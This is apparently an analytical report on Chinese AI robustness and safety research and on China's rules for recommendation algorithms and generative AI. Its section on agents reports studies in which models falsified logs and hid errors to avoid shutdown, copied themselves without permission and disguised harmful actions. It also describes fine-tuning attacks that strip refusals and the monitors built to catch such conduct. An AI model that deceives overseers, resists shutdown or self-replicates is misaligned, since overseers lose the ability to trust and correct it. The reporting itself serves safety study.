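As in the definition of robustness, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and δ is a change to the image whose size ‖δ‖ must stay within the budget ε. The weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ is the classifier with those weights. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and E is the average over all the training data. The attacker solves the inner "max" by finding the change that increases the loss most, and the engineer solves the outer "min" by finding weights that keep the loss small even under that change.

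In practice, training goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of images with their labels.
2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and move the pixels in the direction that raises it.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value, then repeat the second step several times.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and take the next batch.

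Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced a version of adversarial training with a single attacking step in 2014, and Madry and colleagues extended it to many steps in 2018. With ten steps, the computer has to run each batch through the network about eleven times instead of once. Shafahi and colleagues reduced this computation in 2019 by using the same calculation both to alter the images and to update the weights.

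The method doesn't guarantee robustness, because its repeated steps find a damaging change but not necessarily the worst one, and a better search may still break the network. This also makes it easy to overrate a defence. Jin and colleagues report good results for a type of network with stabilised dynamics, which resisted attacks without adversarial training. But the paper they cite is titled *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might Be From Obfuscated Gradients*. Obfuscated gradients hide the information that common attacks use to choose their next step. These attacks then fail even though damaging changes still exist, so a high score against them is weak evidence of robustness.

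### A guarantee by majority vote

Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee. The engineer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, lets the network classify them all and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 how far an attacker can then change the image without changing the result. If there are two classes and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p*, the answer is safe against every change smaller than

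R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the safe radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The reason is that the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the border between the two labels is flat and directly in the attacker's path. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the border is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The majority label changes only when the centre reaches the border, which takes a move of 0.64.

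The guarantee covers only very small changes when they are spread across a whole image. The radius limits the total size of a change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. On a scale where every number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), an attacker could alter one number by almost 0.64 without changing the answer. But if the attacker changes all 150,528 numbers of a small colour image equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0017 to each, less than half of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph.

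More noise increases σ but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. Engineers also have to estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose they test 1,000 copies and accept a 0.1% risk that their estimate is too high, which could make the certificate wrong. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the engineers can put *p* at no more than about 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23.

### Cars, power grids and the proposed research

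Research on self-driving cars shows that attacks can also work in the physical world. The review cites an experiment in which stickers made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign in up to 100% of trials. Other researchers placed a specially shaped object on a vehicle's roof, and a laser-based obstacle detection system very often failed to detect the vehicle. Sunlight, headlights or torchlight falling on a sign in certain ways can also make a classifier misread it. Some of those conditions could arise by chance, without an attacker.

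Engineers have tried to make self-driving cars more robust by training them on data from fog, rain and snow, and by smoothing the paths they predict for surrounding traffic. Jin and colleagues find that most such defences handle only one type of disturbance and offer little assurance for rare combinations of them. Errors can also grow as a car uses each prediction to make its next decision.

Researchers can use physics to make neural networks for power grids more robust. Kirchhoff's current law requires the current flowing into a junction to equal the current flowing out, so engineers can penalise estimates that break the law during training, such as 50 amps entering and 55 leaving. The review reports that this improves ordinary defences. But the physical models are simplified and miss some of the grid's behaviour over time, and false readings that obey the law would not trigger the penalty.

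The authors conclude that cleverer patches are unlikely to close the gap, and propose research on new architectures, new learning methods, and engineering rules that a network cannot break.

Ordinary artificial neurons add up their weighted inputs, so small changes accumulate. In 2021, Bohang Zhang and colleagues built a promising alternative, neurons that compare each input with a stored value and output only the largest difference. If no input changes by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε either, however many inputs there are. A network made of these neurons therefore keeps its answer as long as no pixel changes by as much as half the gap between the two highest scores. These networks have much better guarantees than conventional ones, but they are still less accurate.

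The case for new ways of learning is weaker. Jin and colleagues point out that animals cope with disturbances better than machines do, and describe a brain-inspired design whose connections can still change after training. But the paper they cite for this design is about predicting how long machines will last when their sensors are faulty, so readers cannot easily check the claim.

Rules that a network cannot break would contribute most directly to human control. Engineers can write Kirchhoff's law as an equation, but many safety standards are written in ordinary language. A standard might require a vehicle to "slow down when visibility is poor", and somebody has to decide what counts as poor before a computer can enforce it. The authors call this a hard and open problem.

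### Keeping safeguards in a model that anyone can copy

Chinese work on language models is closer to what people usually call AI safety. Concordia AI summarises it in a newsletter that lists each paper's institutions but not its grants. Most of the papers come from public universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the state probably funds them in part, though NSFC may not have funded any particular one.

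Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune the model (train it a little more on their own examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) describes SDD, a defence from South China University of Technology that teaches a model to answer harmful questions with something harmless and irrelevant. For example, the model might answer a question about building a bomb by explaining how to make coffee. If someone then fine-tunes the model to be harmful, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and is of little use to the attacker. SDD did better than other methods on several benchmarks, but an attacker who has the weights can keep trying new attacks indefinitely.

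A team from Peking University and Tsinghua University tried to remove dangerous knowledge from language models altogether. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, and the team erased part of them with a mathematical operation called a projection. If a projection turns the point (3, 4) into (3, 0), for example, nobody can tell from the result whether the second number was 4 or 400. In tests on science subjects and hazardous material, this made models forget more effectively than other methods did, and the researchers report that retraining cannot bring the knowledge back. However, the mathematics guarantees only that the erased numbers cannot be recovered from what is left. The same knowledge may exist elsewhere in the network, and an attacker may be able to teach it to the model again from outside sources.

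Both methods are examples of the "intrinsic security" that NSFC asked for in its 2024 special programme, and they could serve political control just as well. A developer could use SDD to make it harder for others to remove a model's political limits by retraining it, or use projections to remove a model's knowledge of a banned subject. Nothing in Concordia's summaries suggests that the researchers intended this.

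Safeguards also matter in biology, where some models generate proteins instead of text. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton built a test called SafeProtein from 429 toxins and viral proteins. They got models to reproduce harmful sequences or structures in up to 70% of attempts, despite safety filters. These proteins were already known, and the models reproduced them only on a computer. Making one in a laboratory would take further work.

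### Robots, agents and the inside of models

Other Chinese researchers study models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast Cognitive Revolution, discusses two papers on these models. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) presented attacks through both images and text. *STRONG-VLA* (April 2026) presented a training method to resist such disturbances. Jin and colleagues describe the same problem for cars, but here the attacker can also tamper with text.

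Agents can also misbehave when nobody attacks them. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned company China Mobile. The researchers gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When a model had reason to expect a shutdown, it might falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. Better reasoning changed the misbehaviour from deception to open rule-breaking with a justification, but did not reduce it. These rates come from dilemmas designed to provoke misbehaviour, which are presumably much rarer in everyday use.

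The Shanghai AI Laboratory studied whether agents copy themselves without permission. In one situation, a copy would help the agent handle a sudden rise in workload, and in the other, somebody was cutting the agent's computing resources. The researchers separately recorded whether a model recognised a need to act, formed the intention to copy itself, succeeded, and checked that the copy had solved the problem. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". Recording the stages separately is useful because a model that plans to copy itself and fails calls for a different response from one that succeeds.

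Such experiments depend on realistic test environments, which are laborious to build by hand. A team at Fudan University partly automated this work with AutoControl Arena. Ordinary program code handles the files, databases and tools in a simulated workplace, so they behave consistently, and a language model writes the dialogue. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, whereas stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. If that pattern holds generally, a supervisor who only looks for obvious mistakes will miss more of the harm as models improve.

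Two more projects aim to help the supervisor. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG monitors an agent and explains where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. The laboratory published it in three sizes, with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people had checked. It reports that AgentDoG made these diagnoses better than much larger general models, including GPT-5.2.

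Researchers at Tianjin University assume that some failures will get past safeguards. Their system, AIR, detects incidents while an AI agent is running, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent similar failures. Detection, repair and prevention of repeats each succeeded more than 90% of the time. If each worked in exactly 90% of cases, independently of the others, all three would succeed in only about 73% of cases. AIR also relies on the agent to help repair the damage, which may work badly if the agent is hiding what it did.

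In that case, supervisors would need to see inside the model. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory paper of March 2026, starts from the difference between a model that behaves acceptably and one whose internal representations match the values it expresses. *Safe-SAIL* (2025), by researchers from Renmin University, Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba, uses sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, so that people can try to label each one. This is explainability for supervision, which is much rarer in NSFC's explainable AI grants than explainability for science.

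### What a grant acknowledgement shows

Researchers normally thank their funders at the end of a paper. Jin and colleagues list three NSFC grants, a programme for young teachers and a science programme of Gansu province. These acknowledgements show that public money supported them while they wrote the review, but not that an official asked for new kinds of neuron or a replacement for the standard training method.

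Under NSFC's ordinary grants, researchers choose their own topics. A grant also lasts for years and pays for students and equipment, so one grant number can appear on many papers, including some on subjects that weren't in the application. Papers also have several authors, each with their own funders. According to an index of AI research for the first quarter of 2026, reported in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) ("Six in ten AI papers involve several institutions, 29.9% international collaboration"), universities and public institutes are still the main source of AI research in mainland China. With so many authors on public salaries, some link to state money is almost unavoidable.

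The Shuangqing Forum is stronger evidence of official interest than the grant numbers, because NSFC convened it. But it took place before the review was submitted in July 2025, and none of the titles in the next round of NSFC's explainable AI programme mentioned robustness. If officials planned to act on the discussion, they did not visibly do so in that programme.

The topics researchers choose also suggest that they take their lead from their field more than from a ministry. Labenz found Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models that recognise when someone is testing them, all with close Western counterparts. At the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in July 2026, presenters credited work by American and British groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, on their slides. One professor who had published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues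 did not discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did.

The state influences this research even without choosing each topic. It decides which institutions get money and who can apply, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can set priorities for a large staff. But showing that officials directed a particular paper would require the call for proposals or the contract behind it.

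### How many papers there are

Concordia AI has the best-known count of Chinese research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half year and named 11 key research groups. It counted only papers that concerned frontier models and had a substantial Chinese contribution. By November 2025 its database held more than 700 papers going back to April 2023, an average of about 22 a month.

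The count of 57 for April 2026, which EconoTimes took from Concordia's latest annual report, is almost four times the monthly rate two years earlier. A single month may be unrepresentative because researchers often rush to finish papers before conference deadlines, but Labenz gives a similar range of 50 to 60 a month for mid-2026. His estimate for the United States and other English-speaking countries, from 50 to a few hundred a month, is too wide for a close comparison.

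A count of papers also gives a minor variation on a known attack the same weight as a defence that works. If Concordia still uses its 2024 rule, its count leaves out research on traffic signs, power grids and factory inspection, which is most of what Jin and colleagues review.

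## The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the algorithm registry

Researchers with state grants can mostly choose their own topics, but companies that run recommendation algorithms have had binding duties since 1 March 2022, when the Provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect. The CAC issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator.

Article 2 of the Provisions, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, covers algorithms that generate content, personalise a feed, rank items, filter search results or dispatch work. The rules therefore apply to programs that assign food orders to couriers as well as to video feeds.

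### How a feed chooses the next video

Users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, upload more than 100 million posts a day, and the app has to pick one to show next. Douyin has published an animated demonstration of how it does this. The news site Huanqiu describes the demonstration in *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* ("Douyin launches an 'algorithm experience' mini-program").

The app first cuts the posts down to a shortlist. One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The app multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results to get a score. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for cooking and one for football. A user with (0.9, 0.1) gets a score of 0.72 for a recipe with (0.8, 0) and 0.18 for match highlights with (0.1, 0.9), so the recipe makes the shortlist. Real lists are much longer, and their numbers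 rarely have such clear meanings.

Another model then predicts how the user would respond to each shortlisted video. It learns from likes, follows, shares and viewing time, according to Feng's *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*. The app shows the video with the highest "recommendation value", according to a Douyin explanation reposted in BestHub's *Understanding Douyin's Recommendation Algorithm*.

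The company decides how much each action counts towards that value. Say it gives 1 point for finishing a video, 5 for a like and 20 for a share. If a user has a 60% chance of finishing a news report, a 5% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of sharing it, its value is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.05. For a dance clip the chances are 40%, 8% and 3%, which gives 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4. The app shows the dance clip, and the user's reaction becomes data for the next prediction.

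If the company multiplies the value of all news reports by 1.5, this one's value rises to 1.575 and it ranks first, although the user's tastes have not changed. Much of the argument about the Provisions concerns who may make such adjustments, for what purpose, and who may know about them.

### What the Provisions give users

Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that an algorithm is recommending content. They must also publish the algorithm's basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms "in a suitable manner". The drafters did not define "suitable", so a company can argue that a few general sentences are enough.

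Article 17 requires a company to offer users either recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The company chooses which to offer. If it chooses the first, its app will still rank videos, for instance by their overall popularity.

Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that a company uses to target them, such as "new parent" or "interested in weight loss". Huld (2021), in *China's Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*, considered Article 17 perhaps the most significant of the technical requirements, because companies would have to let people see and edit their profiles. But if an app also stores a user's interests as a long list of unlabelled numbers, deleting the "weight loss" tag may have little effect on the predictions it makes from those numbers.

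When an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the company must give an explanation and bear legal responsibility. The Provisions set no standard for the explanation, so if a user's account suddenly loses its audience, the company could tell them exactly which rule the system applied, or only that it "detected abnormal activity".

Article 21 of the Provisions forbids "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices based on a consumer's habits or tendencies. Chinese consumers complain of 大数据杀熟, the use of data to overcharge regular customers. For example, a travel site might offer a room for 400 yuan to a new visitor and 460 yuan to a loyal customer who never compares prices. The company could still try to defend the difference as a discount for newcomers.

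Article 20 requires platforms to protect the pay, rest and holidays of couriers and drivers, and to improve the algorithms that assign their orders and set their pay, working time and rewards. It does not set a maximum working day or a minimum delivery time.

The draft rules barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", according to Toner and colleagues' edition. The final Article 10 dropped that ban and only stops companies from using illegal or harmful keywords as tags.

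The penalties are small too. Companies that refuse to correct a problem, or whose case is serious, face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but only for breaching certain articles. These don't include the articles on workers, prices and approved content, so officials have to punish breaches of those under other laws, which can carry much larger penalties. In July 2026 the market regulator fined the travel company Ctrip 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its market dominance, as the business newspaper Yicai noted in its editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多"工具"* (2026) ("Regulating platform data and algorithms needs more 'tools'"). That is almost 52,000 times the maximum fine under the Provisions.

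### Staff must be able to overrule the algorithm

Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party expression for uplifting content that supports the official line. Article 11 requires them to show content that fits mainstream values in the most visible places, including front pages, pop-up windows and lists of trending searches. Companies must also set up ways for staff to intervene manually.

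Article 14, however, forbids companies from manipulating rankings and trending lists to influence public opinion or escape supervision. An employee may therefore have a duty to move a patriotic story up the list, but would break the rules by using the same technical operation to move a film star's scandal down for money.

This is one of the few places where binding Chinese rules require a form of human control, since staff must be able to override the algorithm. The purpose is political control. In a commentary on the 2021 draft, The Diplomat accepted many of the concerns about addiction, prices and gig work as genuine, but called the demand to promote mainstream values paternalistic and authoritarian.

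The microblogging platform Weibo shows how companies can meet that demand. *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* ("What kind of internet algorithms do we need today?") by Li Zhengwei, Lei Miaoxin and Zhou Shixing (2025) reports figures that Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, gave at a forum in March 2025. The number of top-ten trending topics hosted by media organisations was 90% higher in the second half of 2024 than in the first. Media organisations were the source of 96% of the year's trending topics on social and current affairs. Weibo also lets them label their posts, for example as original reporting or an official response, and recommends labelled original content more heavily. Under Article 13, platforms may carry news only from organisations that the state has authorised, so these recommendations mostly benefit authorised sources.

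Wang gave these figures at an event organised by the CAC's department for online content, and had a strong incentive to choose impressive ones. Even so, they suggest that Article 11 has had a large effect on what people see.

### Weibo's trending list in the registry

Article 24 requires a company to file an algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Weibo's trending list plainly qualifies, because it shows millions of people what others are discussing. The test has no numerical threshold, and companies also file algorithms whose link to public opinion is weaker, including some for food delivery.

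The algorithm filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, but chatbots must also pass a separate model filing before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that products with generative AI need both filings and other products need only the algorithm filing.

The company logs into an online system and enters its name, the kind of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. Some of Weibo's answers are confidential, but the corresponding questions are partly public. Sheehan and Du (2022) reconstructed them in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* from screenshots in the registry's user manual.

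On the form, a company must name every open-source or self-built data set it used to train the model and give its source. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric data, such as faces or voices, or other personal information.

The manual shows less about the model and its risks. It names the sections "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but doesn't show their questions. Sabio's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from a firm that helps companies enter the Chinese market, adds that filers must describe the responsible staff, the algorithm's functions, security controls, monitoring and emergency procedures.

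The company also uploads a self-assessment of the algorithm's security as a PDF. The CAC doesn't publish these files, and Sheehan and Du could not tell how the CAC defines security. They suggest that an assessment might cover control of public expression, misuse of generative AI or adversarial attacks. For Weibo, an attack could be a network of fake accounts that search for a product until it trends. Article 7 is another clue to the likely contents, since it requires companies to have systems for reviewing their algorithms, considering ethics, protecting data and handling security incidents.

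The CAC then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes an entry, and the company must display the number in its app with a link to the entry. If the documents are incomplete, the CAC refuses the filing and must explain why. The company must update the filing within 10 working days of any change to the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service.

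The public entry is usually a single page with six short answers. Weibo's describes the trending list roughly as

heat = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction coefficient.

If a topic scores 50,000 for searches, 30,000 for discussion and 20,000 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 1.2, its heat is 120,000. A topic with a total of 90,000 and a coefficient of 1.5 would rank higher, with a heat of 135,000. Although the coefficient can change the ranking, the description omits how Weibo calculates it. It also omits how Weibo counts a "discussion", what it does about fake accounts and when staff step in. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could practically have guessed the formula.

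The formula also does not include the extra weight for media content. Weibo started its scheme for working with the media in 2024, after the entry appeared, and would have had to update its filing if the scheme changed any of the information in it.

Article 25 requires only complete paperwork for a filing number, so the number does not certify that an algorithm is safe. Digital Watch's *487 new AI algorithms from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent approved in China* nevertheless describes one batch of filings for deepfake algorithms as approvals. Sabio warns that foreign-owned companies can find it hard to complete a filing, so the CAC may have more discretion in practice.

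That batch also suggests how much the registry has grown since August 2022, when the CAC published its first 30 entries. There seems to be no current public total for recommendation algorithms. More recent official figures cover model filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports that 48 services completed it in January and February 2026.

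### Transparency to users, the public and the state

A user who wants to know why they saw something needs different information from a journalist comparing two platforms or an official investigating one. The Provisions treat these audiences very differently.

| Who learns something | What companies must provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The individual user | Notice, an off switch, control over tags, an explanation of serious effects | A standard for how specific the explanation must be |
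| The public | Basic principles and a short registry entry | Data sets, self-assessments and a way to check the company's description |
| The state | The full filing, preserved records, and help with inspections | The source code, at least in the filing |

The state gets by far the most information. Early reports that companies had to hand over their code appear to be wrong, but the CAC does receive the list of data sets and the self-assessment. Under Article 28, it can also inspect the company and demand technical help. Sheehan and Du point out that Chinese citizens have no part in judging whether an algorithm is biased, and that the government keeps the right to decide what counts as a risk.

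Officials may still not understand everything they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. In July 2026, four years after the registry opened, nine government departments called for platforms to give regulators the "necessary data" about their algorithms, which suggests that the filings did not already contain it.

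The public has learned more about platforms' algorithms since March 2025, when Douyin opened a website about its own. The site had more than two million visits in less than a year. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* ("Platform algorithms move from 'black box' towards transparency"), describes the launch as the first time Douyin had made its algorithm public, although Article 16 had been in force for three years. In August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing ordered large platforms to publish the principles behind their algorithms and collected these disclosures on its WeChat account. The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and Didi, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025).

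These accounts are much better than a one-page entry, but each company writes its own. Someone who watches Douyin's animation can learn what a ranking model is, but not how many points Douyin gives to a share.

Individuals get the least help with the decisions that affect them. Weibo now adds short, useful labels explaining why a topic is trending. Drivers, who depend on an algorithm for their income, are worse off. Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong interviewed ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four cities for *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (2026) ("A political economy of platform labour control"). Drivers commonly "nurtured" their accounts by accepting trips to keep up a hidden weight that they believed would bring better orders. The researchers still describe dispatch as a black box.

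### Can a company document a feed that keeps changing?

The Diplomat's commentary raised a technical objection before the Provisions were final. A feed combines a huge number of signals, many of which change by the minute, and learns from each reaction. A teenager who sees a dangerous stunt at nine o'clock might be shown something else five minutes later. Nobody can reliably repeat the decision, and even the engineers may struggle to explain it. On this view, a filing is out of date by the time an official reads it.

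The objection is strong against explaining single recommendations from a filing, but weaker against filing itself, because some parts of a feed change slowly. A company can document what it wants the algorithm to maximise, which personal data the algorithm uses, how many points a share earns and who may override the ranking. Most people would learn more about Douyin from those facts than from its millions of trained weights.

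Companies can also keep a log. If the app stores the model version, the inputs, the scores of the shortlisted videos and any manual adjustment when it makes a decision, an inspector can reconstruct that decision months later. Doing this for every video would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to check for many kinds of abuse. In February 2026, the market regulator issued voluntary guidelines that encourage platforms to correct risky algorithms and keep complete audit records, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026) ("Algorithms should be transparent, platforms should do their duty"). An inspector can use a log to confirm that the model predicted a 3% chance of a share, but not to find out why. That takes explainability research, little of which is reliable enough for a regulator to use.

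Sheehan and Du defend the registry as a way to inform Chinese officials, who they say "didn't know what they didn't know" before it existed. They argue that the CAC can learn from even a thin filing which algorithms matter and where its knowledge has gaps, and can then demand more information. They compare the registry with the government's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy and which many observers called futile, until officials slowly learned enough to tighten control.

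Later events fit this prediction fairly well, since regulators have added demands almost every year. But the registry may not have caused this, because some of the demands came from the market and labour authorities, who could have made them without the registry.

The registry is more clearly useful to the CAC when a company files something untrue. If a ride-hailing company writes that it sends each order to the nearest driver, and inspectors find that drivers who reject trips wait longer, they can tell that the filing was wrong without understanding the neural network. Article 33 lets regulators cancel a filing obtained with false material and, in grave cases, fine the company and suspend updates to its service.

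Officials can also check an algorithm's results directly. For example, two people can search for the same hotel room at the same time and compare prices, and a courier can count hours worked. Regulators have increasingly relied on such checks.

### The campaign of 2024 and 2025

On 12 November 2024 the four authorities behind the Provisions announced a campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms, to run until 14 February 2025. It belonged to Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), the CAC's long-running series of internet clean-ups. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao lists its targets in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* ("Algorithm compliance from the perspective of the Qinglang campaigns"):

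- repetitive feeds that create "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like
- manipulated trending lists
- harm to couriers, drivers and other gig workers
- price discrimination against regular customers
- too little use of algorithms for socially beneficial purposes

The Provisions already covered all of these. The authorities added a checklist that turned the general duties into items to verify. On information cocoons, for example, companies had to check how users choose their interests, how the platform manages tags, whether its measures against addiction work, and how it protects personal information.

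The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* describes a campaign in three stages. Companies inspected and corrected themselves until the end of December, officials verified the results in January, and an in-depth assessment took place by mid-February. Regulators therefore relied heavily on what the companies reported, as they do with filings.

In May 2025 the CAC announced the results for feeds (Dou 2025, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*). Douyin had introduced a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, an app for social posts and shopping, had a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had changed features too. But a CAC official admitted that some of the tools worked poorly and that the recommended content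 still fell short of public expectations.

More than a year later, the tools had apparently made little difference. Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization write in *"破茧"功能，何以真正破除"信息茧房"* (2026) ("How can 'cocoon-breaking' functions really break information cocoons?") that most platforms put them deep in the settings menu and hardly ever advertise them, so very few people use them. Users who do find them see different material for a while, but the feed soon narrows again unless they respond to it enthusiastically, as one would expect from a ranking model still optimized for likes and viewing time. The Diplomat's commentary had predicted in 2021 that the great majority of users would leave such controls alone, either because they liked the feed or to avoid the effort.

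Wang and Zhang propose more prominent buttons and independent tests of how easy they are to find. They also want platforms to put trusted scientific institutions and mainstream science media on a "white list" and give their posts a higher starting weight. This might well improve the science that people see. It would also give authorised sources another advantage, like the one they already have on Weibo, and feeds could carry more official content without becoming more varied.

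The authorities have continued to punish platforms for the content of their rankings. According to Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, officials warned Weibo and Kuaishou in September 2025 and ordered them to correct their trending lists. The officials had found the lists full of celebrity gossip and trivia. Their complaint did not concern the accuracy of Weibo's formula in the registry.

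### What changed for couriers, drivers and customers

The evidence of change is better for delivery work. In the 2024 campaign, Chinese authorities told platforms to correct algorithms that exploit couriers (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers*, 2024). In December 2024, during the campaign, the food delivery company Meituan introduced a nationwide limit on working time. Its app reminds couriers to rest after eight hours of deliveries in a day and logs them off after twelve.

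The newspaper Workers' Daily looked at the effects in *"防疲劳"机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026) ("After a year of 'anti-fatigue' limits, how can safety and income be balanced?"). One courier, Wan Denghui, had been logged off more than 200 times and told the paper he was now less tired. According to Meituan, 0.54% of couriers reach the limit on an average day, and the average courier makes deliveries for five to six hours.

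The 0.54% figure could mean that every courier reaches the limit about twice a year, or that a small group reaches it almost daily. Wan's case suggests that such a group exists. A courier who switches to a competitor's app after twelve hours would presumably count as having stopped. Some couriers asked station managers to lift the limit during busy periods because they wanted the money.

In January 2026 the Party's cyberspace commission, whose office shares its leadership with the CAC, issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden practices for food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticketing platforms. The CAC then called in 19 large platforms and urged them to fix the listed problems, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). By May, the companies had made 63 improvements and promised another 125 by set deadlines.

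Several of the changes are concrete enough for workers to check. Taobao's instant delivery service and Meituan stopped fining couriers for late deliveries, and JD.com was phasing out such fines. Didi made distance the main factor in assigning trips and lowered its maximum commission from 29% to 27%. It also makes drivers rest for six hours after ten hours online in a day. On the freight platform Huolala, where drivers choose their own jobs, 93% of orders went to drivers by a "nearest first" rule.

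Promises about prices are harder to verify. Platforms pledged not to charge people different prices for the same purchase based on their browsing history, spending or willingness to pay, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Many prices change from minute to minute, so a customer who pays more than a friend cannot easily tell whether demand or a personal profile caused the difference.

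The CAC complained in May that some platforms corrected only selected problems or refused to act until their competitors did. Waiting makes commercial sense, because if one delivery company gives its couriers 15 more minutes per order and the others don't, impatient customers may leave. Requiring every company to change at the same time removes this disadvantage, which is a good argument for binding limits over individual pledges.

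The government is now writing rules for the algorithms that gig-work platforms use. Guidance from April 2026 requires platforms to consult workers' representatives and submit algorithms for review, according to Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026). In October the labour ministry published a 54-article draft of what Yicai Global's *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers, Regulate Platform Algorithms* (2026) describes as the first dedicated regulations on gig work.

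In the Party journal *Qiushi*, Yang Dong's *促进网络平台健康规范发展* (2026) ("Promote the healthy and orderly development of online platforms") acknowledged in December that opaque algorithms, information cocoons and overcharging of regular customers still occur on some platforms despite the older rules. Yang blames the profits from attention, platforms' dual role as competitors and rule-makers in the same market, and the division of responsibility within the state. A single change to an algorithm can affect banned content, competition, personal data and working conditions at once, and each falls under a different law and often a different department.

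## The 2023 rules on generative AI and the tests before launch

A platform can check popular posts before its recommendation algorithm spreads them further, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and employees can't read them all before users do. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. DigiChina published a translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. The CAC and six other departments issued the final text on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

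### What the drafters softened

In the April draft, the CAC required generated content to be "true and accurate". No provider could promise this, because a language model produces likely continuations of a text, and some of them are false. Taken literally, the draft would also have banned generated fiction. Under the final text, providers must instead take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make content more accurate and reliable.

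| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar methods | Providers stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
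| Security assessment | All services to the public | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability |
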